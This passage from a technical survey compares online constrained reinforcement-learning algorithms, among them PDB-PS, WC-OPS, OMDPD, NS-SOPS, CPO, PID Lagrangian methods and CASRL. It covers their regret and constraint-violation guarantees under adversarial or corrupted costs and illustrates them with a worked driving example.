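*Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* replaces full feedback with bandit feedback in an algorithm called PDB-PS. It keeps the rising and falling multiplier, now driven by the costs along the agent's own path, and replaces the projection with a separate update in each state:

π(a|s) ← (1 − 1/T) × [π(a|s) exp(−ηₜ (Q(s,a) − B(s,a))), rescaled] + 1/(TA).

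Q estimates the loss still to come, where the loss at each step is the weighted cost minus the reward, plus a constant that keeps the loss positive. B is a bonus for state-action pairs that the agent can't yet judge well. The agent works state by state, so it doesn't have to solve an optimization problem over all occupancy measures after every episode.

The last term keeps every action's probability at or above 1/(TA), which is 0.00005 for 10,000 episodes and two actions. BCOMD uses a similar minimum. The proof needs this minimum to establish low regret over every stretch of episodes, a property that PDGD-OPS gets from its gradient steps.

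The rates are the same as with full feedback, but the constants are worse, and the minimum run length for the driving task rises from 2.4 billion to about 2.4 trillion episodes.

The paper also proves the other guarantee for the same algorithm, that regret against the best fixed policy that is safe in every episode grows as √T/ρ². Such a policy never has a positive penalty, so it can replace the mixture in the second step of the derivation above, and the agent then has to match the policy's whole return instead of a share. If the run is too short or the margin too small for the multiplier argument, regret against this policy and net violation still grow at most as T^(3/4), but there is no similar fallback for the guarantee of a share.

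### A safe set that moves

The violation bounds of PDGD-OPS and PDB-PS grow as the margin shrinks, and an adversary can make the margin tiny. In *Beyond Slater's Condition*, Stradi and colleagues remove the margin from the violation bound by dropping the multiplier. Like SV-OPS, their algorithm WC-OPS restricts the agent to policies that look safe under optimistic cost estimates.

What differs is how WC-OPS averages costs. After each visit to a pair, the agent updates its estimate ĉ with the observed cost c:

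ĉ ← (1 − w) ĉ + w c, with w = (1 + Γ)/N,

where N is the number of visits. While the run's net violation stays below an allowance of order √t, Γ is zero and ĉ is the ordinary average of all past costs. Above the allowance, Γ grows with the excess, up to a cap, and recent costs count for more. After 7,000 slow trips, for example, one new observation normally closes 1/7,000 of the gap between the estimate and the new cost. With Γ = 699 it closes a tenth, so seven observations close about half.

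This handles the problem of stale data neatly, since the agent starts forgetting only when its old estimates have visibly led to violations. But the allowance is very large. In a driving run of 20,000 episodes with an error probability of 5%, it reaches about 20,000 units after 10,000 episodes, which is more than the agent could accumulate by driving fast in every episode of the run. Γ would stay at zero throughout, and WC-OPS would react to a change in costs as slowly as SV-OPS does. Even if the agent always drove fast, it would take about 100,000 episodes to use up the allowance.

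WC-OPS keeps net violation within order √t after every episode t, whatever the adversary does and whatever the margin. This is an anytime guarantee, while the bounds of PDGD-OPS and PDB-PS apply to the end of the run. In 10,000 episodes of the original driving task, for example, an agent that drove fast for the first 3,000 and slowly for the rest would finish with a net violation of zero, but after 3,000 episodes it would have been at 2,100. An anytime bound of order √t rules this out in long runs, but it still allows an agent to drive slowly first and fast later. After 5,000 slow episodes, the agent would have 1,500 units of slack, enough for more than 2,100 fast trips in a row without its net violation rising above zero. WC-OPS also has a bound of order √t on positive violation, but only for random costs.

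The return that WC-OPS guarantees still depends on a margin per step, σ, which some policy must keep in every state it reaches and with every action it takes. The guarantee is a share σ/(1 + σ) of the best return that any policy could earn without the constraint. A ten-step task with σ = 0.2 has a total margin of 2, and the share is again 17%. If five of the ten steps instead leave no slack whatever the agent does, and the other five leave 0.4 each, the total margin is still 2, but σ and the guaranteed share are both zero.

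WC-OPS improves on PDGD-OPS mainly in its violation bound. The unconstrained comparator adds little, because the mixture argument for PDGD-OPS also covers the unconstrained optimum. That argument requires only that the excess be at most H, not that the comparator be safe on average.

In their main experiments, Stradi and colleagues used random costs, for which strong competing methods exist. WC-OPS had about the same regret as an algorithm that solves a linear program in every episode, and it violated the constraints less.

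### A price that never falls

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bounds positive violation when an adversary sets the costs. It compares the agent with the best fixed policy that is safe in every episode.

Their algorithm, OMDPD, counts only the excess:

λ ← λ + a · max(0, Cₜ(πₜ) − α),

where a is a constant. Slack never lowers λ, so λ/a is the total positive violation so far. The agent then improves its policy on the objective

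R(π) − β exp(βλ) · max(0, Cₜ(π) − α).

The objective weights excess cost by β exp(βλ), which grows exponentially with past violation, and also includes a quadratic term. Each policy update has two steps. In the second, the agent uses the latest objective as a forecast of the next one, so its regret depends on how much consecutive gradients differ. Zhu and colleagues show that regret stays below a constant when the simulator is accurate and the reward function is fixed.

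The exponential is what makes the proof work without a margin. Leaving out the size of the task, the analysis gives

exp(βλ) + a · regret ≤ order √T + β√T · exp(βλ).

If β is a small enough multiple of 1/√T, the last term is at most half of exp(βλ), and moving it to the left side bounds regret at order √T. The violation bound relies on regret being at least −HT, which holds because the agent can outperform the comparator by at most HT over the run. This limits exp(βλ) to order T, and therefore λ to order √T log T. Estimating the transitions adds terms of order √T to both bounds.

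In the driving task, the max(0, ·) also changes the effect of a wrong multiplier. The agent's objective rises with the share of fast trips up to 30%, then falls if the multiplier is above 0.6. Multipliers of 0.9 and 5 therefore give the same best policy, so a high multiplier left over from an earlier period does not make the agent drive too slowly.

This matters when the reward of *slow* alternates between 0.4 and 0.1, because an ordinary multiplier then has to climb from 0.6 to 0.9 in every cycle, with new violations each time. With a = 1 and β = 0.01, for example, OMDPD's multiplier needs about 409 units of positive violation to reach 0.6 for the first time, compared with 60 for an ordinary multiplier with a step size of 0.01. It needs another 41 units to go from 0.6 to 0.9, and is then high enough for every later cycle.

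However, the theorem does not cover this use. The introduction mentions adversarial rewards, but the problem statement and proof assume that rewards come from one fixed distribution, and the agent estimates them by averaging all past rewards. The agent must also see the complete cost function after each episode, although it sees rewards only along its path.

The word "anytime" in the title refers to a limit that applies in every episode. The bound on total positive violation is for the end of a run of known length T, because β depends on T. It also applies weakly to earlier episodes. Total positive violation never decreases, so the total after 1,000 of 10,000 episodes can't exceed the bound for 10,000. As with the other algorithms, the constants are large. For two actions and 10,000 one-step episodes, the proof's bound is more than 50,000 units of positive violation, although driving fast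 every time would produce only 7,000.

Zhu and colleagues tested OMDPD on a random task with five states, three actions and five steps. Over 3,000 episodes, cumulative violation grew more and more slowly. They called the costs adversarial but drew them independently from a list of seven values between −1 and 1, which makes this a weak test of adversarial costs. The theorem also requires that some policy be safe in all 3,000 episodes, which is very unlikely with costs drawn this way. The reported results cover violation but not return, so they don't show how much reward the agent gave up for safety.

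### The four guarantees side by side

The table gives the guarantees for adversarial costs, omitting logarithmic factors and dependence on the size of the task. None of the algorithms requires a safe policy or its margin in advance.

| | PDGD-OPS | PDB-PS | WC-OPS | OMDPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | gradient step; multiplier rises and falls | exponential step in each state; multiplier rises and falls | exponential step within a moving safe set; no multiplier | two-step mirror descent; price only rises |
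| Feedback | full | bandit | bandit | full for costs, bandit for rewards |
| Rewards | adversarial | adversarial | adversarial | fixed distribution |
| Comparator | safe on average | safe on average, or safe in every episode | best policy without the constraint | safe in every episode |
| Return | share ρ/(H + ρ), less √T/ρ² | share ρ/(H + ρ), less √T/ρ²; or regret √T/ρ² | share σ/(1 + σ), less √T | regret √T |
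| Violation | net, √T/ρ² | net, √T/ρ² | net, √t after every episode t | positive, √T |

### Which promise suits a deployed system?

The case for a guaranteed share is strongest when later savings can make up for early overspending, as with an advertiser's yearly budget. A comparator that must meet the budget every day is too weak a benchmark in that setting. The share also gives the operator a lower bound that she can calculate from the margin before the run starts, whereas low regret against an always-safe policy does not show how much that policy earns.

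When lower costs later can't make up for an earlier excess, as with crashes, the operator does not want that comparator's return, or a share of it.

Another reason to prefer the always-safe comparator is that an agent with low regret against the best always-safe policy also earns the guaranteed share, up to the regret. The mixture behind the share is itself safe in every episode, so the best always-safe policy earns at least as much. But an agent that earns only the guaranteed share can fall far short of that policy. In the driving run where the cost of *slow* rises from 0 to 0.2 halfway through, the best always-safe policy drives fast 12.5% of the time and earns 0.475 per episode. That is about ten times the guaranteed share of 0.048, and 89% of what the best policy that is safe on average earns. With more episodes, a low-regret agent's average return gets closer to 0.475, but the guaranteed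 share doesn't rise.

The always-safe comparator also has a weakness, because one bad episode can substantially lower its return. For example, if a storm on one trip out of 10,000 gives *slow* a safety cost of 0.29, a fixed policy that is safe even in the storm can drive fast only 1.4% of the time. Its return is then 0.408 instead of about 0.58. The share falls to 1%, or less than 0.006 per episode, because its margin also comes from the worst episode.

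Both guarantees compare the agent with a fixed policy, so neither requires the agent to adapt. An agent that drove fast on 12.5% of trips from the start would have no regret against the best always-safe policy, even though it could safely have earned 0.105 more per episode before the cost changed.

For most deployed systems, low regret against an always-safe policy seems the better guarantee, and an advertiser can still quote the share that follows from it. PDB-PS gives both guarantees, so its operator doesn't have to choose. Where harm can't be undone, though, the kind of violation matters more than the comparator. PDB-PS bounds only net violation, so careful driving at other times may offset a collision. OMDPD bounds positive violation, but only if the rewards don't change and someone can report the full costs after every episode.

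## 2024 to 2026: guarantees that weaken with the amount of disturbance

PDGD-OPS and PDB-PS guarantee √T regret against the best policy that is safe on average if the costs come from a fixed distribution. If they don't, the algorithms guarantee only a share of that policy's return. A single disturbed episode in 10,000 is enough to lose the stronger guarantee. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, by Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, replaces this jump with a gradual decline. Its main result is that, under bandit feedback, static regret and positive violation both grow at most as √T + C, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the task. C is the corruption, which measures how far the rewards and costs stray from fixed values. The work first circulated in 2024 under a different title, with the same main result, and appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS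 in 2025.

### Distance from a fixed reference

Let r̄ₜ(s,a) be the mean reward of a state-action pair in episode t. The reward corruption is the smallest possible value of

Σₜ Σ_{s,a} |r̄ₜ(s,a) − r(s,a)|

over all fixed reward functions r. The cost corruption has the same form, with the largest distance among the constraints in each episode, and C is the larger of the two totals. The transition probabilities are unknown but do not change.

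C depends only on the means, so a cost that varies randomly from day to day adds nothing to C if its mean stays the same. The reference is the minimising r, and the agent never needs to know it. If *slow* normally costs 0 in the driving task but costs 1 in each of 20 storms scattered over the run, the best reference for *slow* is 0 and C is 20.

### NS-SOPS: confidence intervals that allow for storms

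The basic algorithm, NS-SOPS, takes C as an input. It averages all the rewards and costs it has seen for each state-action pair, and it puts a confidence width around each average. For costs, the width is

√(ln(2mTSA/δ) / (2N)) + C/N + C/T,

or 1 if that is smaller, where N is the number of visits, m the number of constraints and δ the allowed probability of error. The width for rewards is the same without the m.

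The first term covers ordinary noise. The second covers the case where every disturbance fell in an episode in which the agent visited this pair, which would shift the average of N observations by at most C/N. The third is needed because the comparator has to be safe under the average costs of the whole run, which can differ from the reference by C/T. With 20 storms in a run of 20,000 episodes and δ = 5%, the noise term for *slow* is 0.032 after 7,000 slow trips, and the two corruption terms add only 0.004.

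After each episode, the agent solves a linear program much like the one for a known CMDP. It adds the widths to the reward estimates and subtracts them from the cost estimates, then looks for the occupancy measure with the highest return among those that meet the threshold under some plausible transition model. If no occupancy measure meets it, the agent may play any policy. With high probability, every policy that is safe on average passes this optimistic test, so the agent can always choose the comparator.

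The violation bound then comes from adding up three kinds of error:

1. The costs of each episode differ from the reference. Over the run, this adds at most C.
2. The optimistic estimates can be too low by twice the width. The noise terms shrink as 1/√N and add up to order √T. The C/N terms add up to C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), or about C ln T for each pair, and the C/T terms add at most another C for each pair.
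3. The transition model is imperfect, which again adds order √T.

The total is of order HS√(AT) + SA·C·ln T, ignoring logarithms in the first term. The regret bound has the same form and almost the same proof.

For the driving task with 10,000 episodes and δ = 5%, the proof bounds the positive violation at about 2,700 units without corruption, plus about 50 for each unit of C. With 20 storms the bound is about 3,700, compared with 7,000 for driving fast every time. This is loose, but it rules out driving fast every time, whereas many of the bounds above rule out nothing in a run of realistic length. The bound is worse for larger tasks. The agent doesn't know which state-action pair a disturbance hit, so it widens the interval of every pair by the full C/N. With 100 states and 10 actions, each unit of corruption adds more than 30,000 to the bound over a million episodes.

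### Guessing C

If the designer overestimates C, the comparator remains available, but the agent becomes too permissive and both bounds grow with the guess instead of the true C. If the designer underestimates C, the violation bound still holds, but the best policy can be excluded from the optimistic set. This can happen because a few bad episodes make a good action look unsafe, and an agent that avoids the action collects little data to correct the mistake.

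Stradi and colleagues therefore run several copies of NS-SOPS, with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A run of 10,000 episodes needs 14 copies. In each episode, a master algorithm, Lag-FTRL, picks one copy at random according to its current weights and plays that copy's policy. Only that copy learns from the episode.

The master can't rank the copies by reward, because a copy with a very large guess will happily play unsafe policies that earn more. Wei and colleagues had the same problem when their outer bandit chose among variation budgets. Here the score of an episode is

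return − Λ × (positive violation), with Λ = (Hm + 1)/ρ,

where ρ is the Slater margin under the average costs of the run. The return is the one observed, and the violation is an estimate from the copy's own cost averages. With several constraints, the score adds up their violations.

For the driving task Λ is 6.7, far above the optimal multiplier of 0.6. As in OMDPD, counting only the excess keeps such a high multiplier from favouring too much caution:

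| Share of fast | Return | Cost | Score with net violation | Score with positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | −3.67 | −3.67 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.4 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.40 |

The driver who never goes fast has the highest net score, but the best safe policy has the highest positive score. Stradi and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy can have a higher positive score than the best safe one once the multiplier is at least H/ρ. The designer can therefore fix Λ in advance and needs only a lower bound on ρ. The positive score also falls smoothly at the threshold, whereas a barely unsafe block lost its entire reward under Wei and colleagues' score.

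The master could also discard the right guess too early, because a copy that it rarely picks has little data and performs badly. To prevent this, Lag-FTRL keeps every weight at or above 1/T and gives a copy a bonus whenever its weight falls to a new low. It also uses a stabilised version of NS-SOPS, whose performance worsens in a controlled way when it receives only part of the data.

Regret and positive violation remain of order √T + C, but the bounds grow with the square of the number of constraints and contain an extra term of order H·m²·S²A²·ln³T, multiplied by another slowly growing factor. For 10,000 driving episodes, this term alone is about 16,000 before constants. The theorem shows that not knowing C leaves the rate unchanged, but for runs of that length the bound is too large to be useful.

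### Storms and lasting changes

Corruption and the variation budget can rank the same changes in opposite orders. The table shows how much several changes in the cost of one action add to each measure over 10,000 episodes. The last two columns give the corresponding rates, omitting constants and factors that depend on the size of the task.

| Change in the cost of one action | Variation B | Corruption C | √T + C | B^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
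|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 1 in 100 scattered episodes | 200 | 100 | 200 | 2,710 |
| Up by 1 halfway, for good | 1 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 464 |
| Up by 0.2 halfway, for good | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 271 |
| Up by 0.2 in even steps over the run | 0.2 | 500 | 600 | 271 |
| Up by 0.2 for the last 100 episodes | 0.2 | 20 | 120 | 271 |

Suppose k disturbances each last one episode and change a single entry by at most 1. The corruption C is then at most k, while each disturbance adds at most 2 to the variation, because the entry changes once when the disturbance starts and again when it ends. A lasting switch like the one in the second row gives C = T/2, which makes the √T + C bound linear in T and therefore useless.

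The rates are not directly comparable, since the variation results use a different comparator and bound only net violation. Still, corruption is the stricter measure. The distance between two consecutive episodes is at most the sum of their distances from the reference, so the variation in rewards or costs is at most twice the corruption. Low variation doesn't imply low corruption, though, because a single lasting change adds to the variation only once but to the corruption in every episode that differs from the reference.

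The weakness affects the algorithm's behaviour as well as the proof. In the earlier driving run of 20,000 episodes, where the cost of *slow* rises from 0 to 0.2 halfway, C is 2,000. An agent that kept driving fast 30% of the time would accumulate 1,400 units of positive violation. NS-SOPS with the correct C does worse than this even before the cost changes. Once it has tried both actions, this large C makes its intervals so wide that it drives fast in about 3,600 consecutive episodes, accumulating roughly 2,500 units.

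With a small guess for C, the agent would behave better early on, but it would react to the change about as slowly as SV-OPS because neither NS-SOPS nor its master algorithm discards old data.

The timing of a change also matters. If the cost of *slow* rises to 0.2 after the first 100 of 10,000 episodes, the later cost becomes the reference and the corruption is only 20. The bound then requires the agent to learn the new limit, but only because the old cost applied for too few episodes to add much corruption. If the rise comes 100 episodes before the end, the corruption is again 20, but the run ends before recovery could matter.

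So this guarantee suits sensors that fail now and then, or roads with occasional storms. It does not describe recovery from a lasting change mid-run. An operator who expects such a change and needs a bound on positive violation could consider OMDPD, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, if the reward distribution is fixed.

### When a saving can repay an excess

Stradi and colleagues present their bound on positive violation, which they justify with the example of crashes, as an advance over Ding and Lavaei and over Wei and colleagues. When the corruption C is small, such a bound is consistent with competing against a policy that is safe only on average, even though such a policy can in general be unsafe half the time. A policy that meets the threshold under the average costs can exceed it in individual episodes only as far as those episodes differ from the average. Its own positive violation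 is therefore at most 2C, so a small C makes it nearly safe throughout.

Some of the violation is also unavoidable. In a storm where *slow* and *fast* both cost 1, any policy exceeds the limit by 0.7, so 100 such storms cause 70 units of positive violation even if the driver knows about them in advance. A bound on positive violation that holds for every task must therefore grow in proportion to C.

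The argument against letting violations cancel out is convincing for crashes, but not for the energy systems that Ding and Lavaei had in mind or for a yearly advertising budget. Counting each day of above-average spending as a violation would penalize a bidder for buying more when prices were good.

Lunghi's 2024 master's thesis, *Dealing with non-stationarity in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also mentions robots with limited battery capacity, which fall in between. Suppose the battery holds 2 units and starts full, each fast trip uses 1 unit, a slow trip uses none, and the charger restores 0.3 after every trip. Three fast trips followed by seven slow ones have a net violation of 0 and a positive violation of 2.1, and so do ten trips of which the first, fourth and seventh are fast. But the first robot runs out of power on its third trip, while the second is never more than 0.9 units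 below full after charging. Taking slow trips beforehand wouldn't help the first robot, because its battery is already full.

What matters for the battery is the running deficit,

deficit ← max(0, deficit + cost − α),

and whether it ever exceeds the capacity. This is the same calculation as the virtual queue of the 2020 algorithm. Positive violation is the safer default of the two standard measures, because a bound on it also bounds the net sum and the deficit. For constraints with a store behind them, however, it can rule out perfectly good behaviour.

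### Ignoring changes in the rewards

The corruption C also counts changes in the rewards, which makes the guarantee unnecessarily weak. If the reward of *slow* alternates between 0.4 and 0.1 while all costs stay fixed, C is 1,500 after 10,000 episodes and grows in proportion to T. Yet SV-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, achieves √T for both regret and positive violation in this situation. NS-SOPS can't, because it plans with average past rewards.

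Lunghi's thesis partly solves this problem for CMDPs by adapting an algorithm for unconstrained MDPs with arbitrary rewards. The adapted algorithm achieves √T regret and √T + C positive violation, where C now measures only the disturbance in the costs. However, the agent has to know C.

In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), Stradi and colleagues remove that requirement for problems with a single state, or multi-armed bandits (MABs). They also criticise the earlier master procedure for being complicated and for its quadratic dependence on the number of constraints. If the agent sees the costs of all actions after each episode, their algorithm achieves √T + C for both regret and positive violation without guesses or a master procedure. The agent needs to see the reward of only the action it took.

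The trick is to leave C out of the confidence intervals altogether. The agent averages past costs, allows for noise only, and restricts itself to the strategies that look safe. The best strategy x* may then fall outside this set. But after t episodes it misses by at most about 2C/t, so a mixture that gives x* a weight of

ρ/(ρ + 2C/t)

and the safest strategy the rest is always inside. Here ρ is the margin that the safest strategy keeps in every episode. For C = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the weight on x* is 33% after 100 episodes, 83% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000.

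The agent must therefore track a target that moves towards x*. As in the 2020 algorithm, each update mixes in a little of the uniform strategy. For the proof, Stradi and colleagues divide the run into phases of doubling length and keep the target fixed within each, so it moves only about log₂T times. The gap between the target and x* reduces the total return by at most (2C/ρ) log₂T.

Dividing by ρ reintroduces a problem with storms, because one strategy must be strictly safe in every episode, whereas the 2024 master needs a margin only on average over the run. A single storm in which *slow* has a safety cost of 0.29 reduces ρ to 0.01, and although C is only 0.29, the term above comes to about 770 for 10,000 episodes. If the safety cost of *slow* reaches 0.3 during the storm, the theorem doesn't apply. The result therefore excludes some of the brief, severe disturbances for which a corruption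 bound is otherwise most useful. It also doesn't help with lasting changes, since the agent still averages over its whole history.

The regret guarantee is much weaker with bandit feedback on costs. The error in an action's estimated cost shrinks only when the agent takes that action, and when rewards change arbitrarily, the agent may not take the right actions often enough. So it first has to try every action T^β times, where the designer chooses β. Regret then grows as √T + T^β + C·T^(1−β) and positive violation as √T + T^β + C. This version also requires a single action that is strictly safe in every episode.

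For T = 10,000 and C = 20, setting β to 1/2 gives a regret of order 2,100 and a violation of order 120. With β = 3/4, they are about 1,200 and 1,000. At β = 1/2, the regret bound is useless once C reaches √T, which is 100 in this example. If the rewards change as little as the costs, the 2024 procedure's rate of √T + C is better than the newer algorithm's.

Stradi and colleagues conjecture that when C is of order √T, any algorithm that keeps positive violation at order √T in one task must have regret of a higher order than √T in another. They have not been able to prove this because the hard tasks would have to combine random noise with deliberate disturbance, and the standard proof techniques handle only one or the other.

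All of these 2026 theorems concern single-state problems. Extending them to CMDPs seems plausible with full feedback on costs, but forced exploration looks harder to extend. A bandit agent can take any action in any round, whereas a CMDP agent must first reach the right state, and some states may come up in only one episode in a thousand. Neither Lunghi's algorithm nor the 2026 results provide a guarantee for CMDPs with bandit feedback, arbitrary rewards and an unknown C.

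## Neural-network methods: multipliers, controllers and limits that adapt

Most of the algorithms described so far keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot that observes a dozen joint angles and a distance scan. Methods for robots and driving simulators use neural networks instead. One network gives the policy, and others, called critics, predict future reward and cost. These methods are not guaranteed to recover when costs change, but their update rules show what happens first after a change, and the driving task is small enough to work through the updates by hand.

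### 2017: small steps from a safe policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a training method, CPO, that bounds the constraint violation after every update. They discount future costs, so a cost k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its size. Here γ is a number just below 1, not the Slater margin. The agent collects a batch of episodes with its current policy πₖ and then chooses the next policy π to

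maximise the average of A_R(s,a)

subject to C(πₖ) + (average of A_C(s,a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ α

and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

The advantage A_C(s,a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following πₖ, and A_R is the same for reward. The averages use the states that πₖ visited and the actions that π would take there, so the agent can predict the cost of π without running it. The prediction is reliable only when π is close to πₖ, so the last line keeps π within a "trust region" of radius δ, where D is the average relative entropy between the two policies. In practice, the agent solves an approximate problem with a linear objective, a linear cost constraint and a quadratic distance, as *TRC* (2023) describes.

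Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's discounted cost is at most

α + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents CPO in terms of this per-update bound. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows an excess of 140, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. It also assumes that the next policy faces the same task as the last batch.

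Suppose the cost of *slow* rises from 0 to 0.2 in the driving task, so the agent's average cost goes from 0.30 to 0.44. The agent should cut its share of fast trips from 30% to 12.5%, but with δ = 0.01 it can only get to 23.7% in one update. No policy in the trust region is safe, so the problem above has no solution. An implementation therefore needs a fallback, such as a step that only reduces cost. With that fallback, the share goes from 30% to 23.7%, 17.9%, 12.7% and finally 12.5%. If each batch has 100 episodes, the positive violation totals about 27 units.

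Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that always has a solution if the first policy is safe. A rise in cost during a run breaks that condition.

This calculation assumes that the agent measures its current cost from the new batch. *TRC* writes the same quantity as the expected output of an ideal critic. If an implementation instead uses a learned critic trained before the change, the cost estimate is still 0.30, which gives the agent no reason to slow down. A critic that corrects 10% of its error per update would need seven updates to halve that error.

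CPO handles a change in rewards better. It recomputes the trade-off between reward and cost at every update, so it has no outdated multiplier to correct. When the reward of *slow* falls to 0.1, an agent with accurate estimates still chooses *fast* 30% of the time and violates no constraint.

### 2019: PPO with a Lagrange multiplier

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a simpler way to keep updates small. The agent takes several gradient steps on each batch but gains nothing from changing the probability of a sampled action by more than a set fraction. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared constrained methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. Stooke and colleagues report that simple multiplier methods matched or beat CPO in that comparison, and they use PPO with a multiplier as their own baseline.

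After each batch, this baseline updates

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (C − α))

and moves the policy along the gradient of

(R − λC) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing very large steps. At λ = 0.6, for instance, the reward weight is 0.625 and the cost weight is 0.375.

The rule for λ is the same as in the theoretical algorithms, so with K_I = 0.01 the rise in the cost of *slow* again requires 15 units of excess cost. But the agent now updates λ once per batch instead of once per episode. Each batch in Stooke and colleagues' experiments has 128 steps from each of 104 parallel simulations, or about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps. At that batch size, 15 units of excess cost summed over updates is about 200 units summed over episodes.

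Cost critics delay the response further. The multiplier uses costs measured in the latest batch, but the gradient also depends on which actions led to those costs, which the agent estimates partly from its cost critic. With the settings used by Stooke and colleagues, the critic's forecast has more weight than the observed costs from about 23 steps ahead. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent can therefore detect that its total cost is too high and still penalize the wrong actions.

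### 2020: adding proportional and derivative terms

An engineer would recognise the multiplier as an integral controller, since it responds to the sum of all past errors. Stooke and colleagues turn it into a PID controller, the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at a set value, by adding a proportional and a derivative term. With Δ = C − α, the new rule is

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev)),

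where C_prev is an earlier cost measurement. The proportional term reacts to the current excess. The derivative term reacts to a rise in cost even while the cost is still below the threshold, and it ignores falls.

The table shows the multiplier after the cost of *slow* rises, assuming that the share of fast trips stays at 30%. It uses K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 1.

| Updates after the change | Integral only | With proportional term | With both terms |
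|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.741 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.603 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 8 | 0.611 | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| 108 | 0.751 | 0.891 | 0.891 |

The plain multiplier takes 108 updates to exceed its new optimal value of 0.75. The proportional term reduces this to eight. With the derivative term, the multiplier exceeds 0.75 after one update, but only briefly.

The real controller is slower because Stooke and colleagues smooth the noisy cost measurements. Each new measurement has a weight of 5% in the proportional term, so this term takes 14 updates to reflect half of a jump in cost. The derivative term uses less smoothing and compares costs 15 updates apart, so its response is weaker at first but lasts longer.

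The proportional term also leaves the net violation unchanged. This term shrinks with the excess, so the integral term must eventually supply the whole 0.75 by itself, which still takes 15 units of net violation. The controller can, however, remove the overshoot and the swings that follow, which would otherwise add to the positive violation.

Neither term helps at first if only the reward changes. When *slow* loses most of its reward, the cost stays at 0.30 until the agent starts driving fast more often, and the controller has nothing to react to before then.

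A less prominent part of the same paper may be more useful here. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient by the ratio

β = |gradient of R| / |gradient of C|,

so that reward and cost pull equally hard at λ = 1. They introduced the ratio to make the controller easier to tune across tasks. In the driving task, β is 0.6 originally, 0.9 after the reward change and 0.75 after the cost change, which are exactly the three optimal multipliers. The rescaled multiplier therefore belongs at 1 in all three cases. With accurate gradients, the reward change would then cause no violations at all. The cost change would still cause some, because λ has to rise above 1 for a while to bring down the share of fast trips, but it ends where it began, so the net violation is zero. In a large network the gradients are noisy, and Stooke and colleagues tested the method by multiplying rewards by 0.1 or 10 for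 a whole run, not in the middle of one.

Their experiments give little evidence about recovery from a rise in cost. In two tasks they raised the limit mid-run, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100, which made the task easier. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit. In runs with a constant limit, a large K_I also removed the oscillations, but it drove the multiplier between extremes and lowered the return. Adding the proportional term at a moderate K_I kept the return high. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between the PID controller and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning, although its plain multiplier used a trust-region method instead of PPO.

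### 2021: working out what has changed

All these methods change the policy only after costs exceed the limit. An agent could instead detect changes in its environment and adjust before violations add up. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed an early method of this kind, CASRL, in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*.

In this setting, hidden parameters such as the mass of an object change at the start of every episode and then stay fixed. The agent has a prior model of the dynamics, learned in a simulator without disturbances. A second network predicts the prior model's error from the *context*, meaning all transitions seen so far in the current episode. This network compresses the context into a random vector whose spread reflects the agent's remaining uncertainty. Nothing needs retraining when the parameters change, because new transitions give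 a new vector.

The agent then plans 20 steps ahead. It samples many action sequences, simulates each of them several times and scores a sequence by

total reward − λ × (number of safety conditions broken).

The multiplier is fixed and so large that no reward can offset breaking even one condition. The agent picks the action sequence with the best average over its worst simulated outcomes, takes the first action and plans again. At the start of an episode, the context is empty and the error model is unreliable, so a plan must also be safe according to the prior model alone.

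Chen and colleagues tested CASRL on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In one, a cart swings up a pole without letting it pass certain angles. The pole's length and both masses are 0.6 in training and vary between 0.2 and 1.0 afterwards. In the other, a robot arm brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, who moves at a different speed in each episode. CASRL had higher returns and lower violation rates than a meta-learning method that retrains its network online. PCPO, a descendant of CPO, also did worse than CASRL because it could not adapt to the disturbances. Removing CASRL's prior-model condition raised violations noticeably but hardly affected the return. The paper gives these results only as curves and heat maps.

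CASRL has no budget or multiplier to adjust. It forbids all violations and assumes that the agent knows from the start which states and actions are safe. It becomes more cautious when its predictions become uncertain, but it doesn't compare how fast the environment changes with how fast it learns. Three papers from 2026 add forecasts of future changes, and two of them make that comparison. Tomashevskiy, of McMaster University in Canada, wrote all three alone. They rely mainly on one task in the simulator highway-env, in which a car merges into motorway traffic.

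### May 2026: from a remaining budget to a limit on one action

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds a safety layer called LILAC+ to an ordinary learning agent. The layer checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. The limits depend on traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the level of sensor noise. LILAC+ forecasts these conditions from how often they have changed before, and it requires larger gaps between vehicles when it forecasts denser traffic.

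It also divides the speed at which the context is about to change by the speed at which the agent can adapt:

ρ = (forecast change in context / forecast horizon) / adaptation speed.

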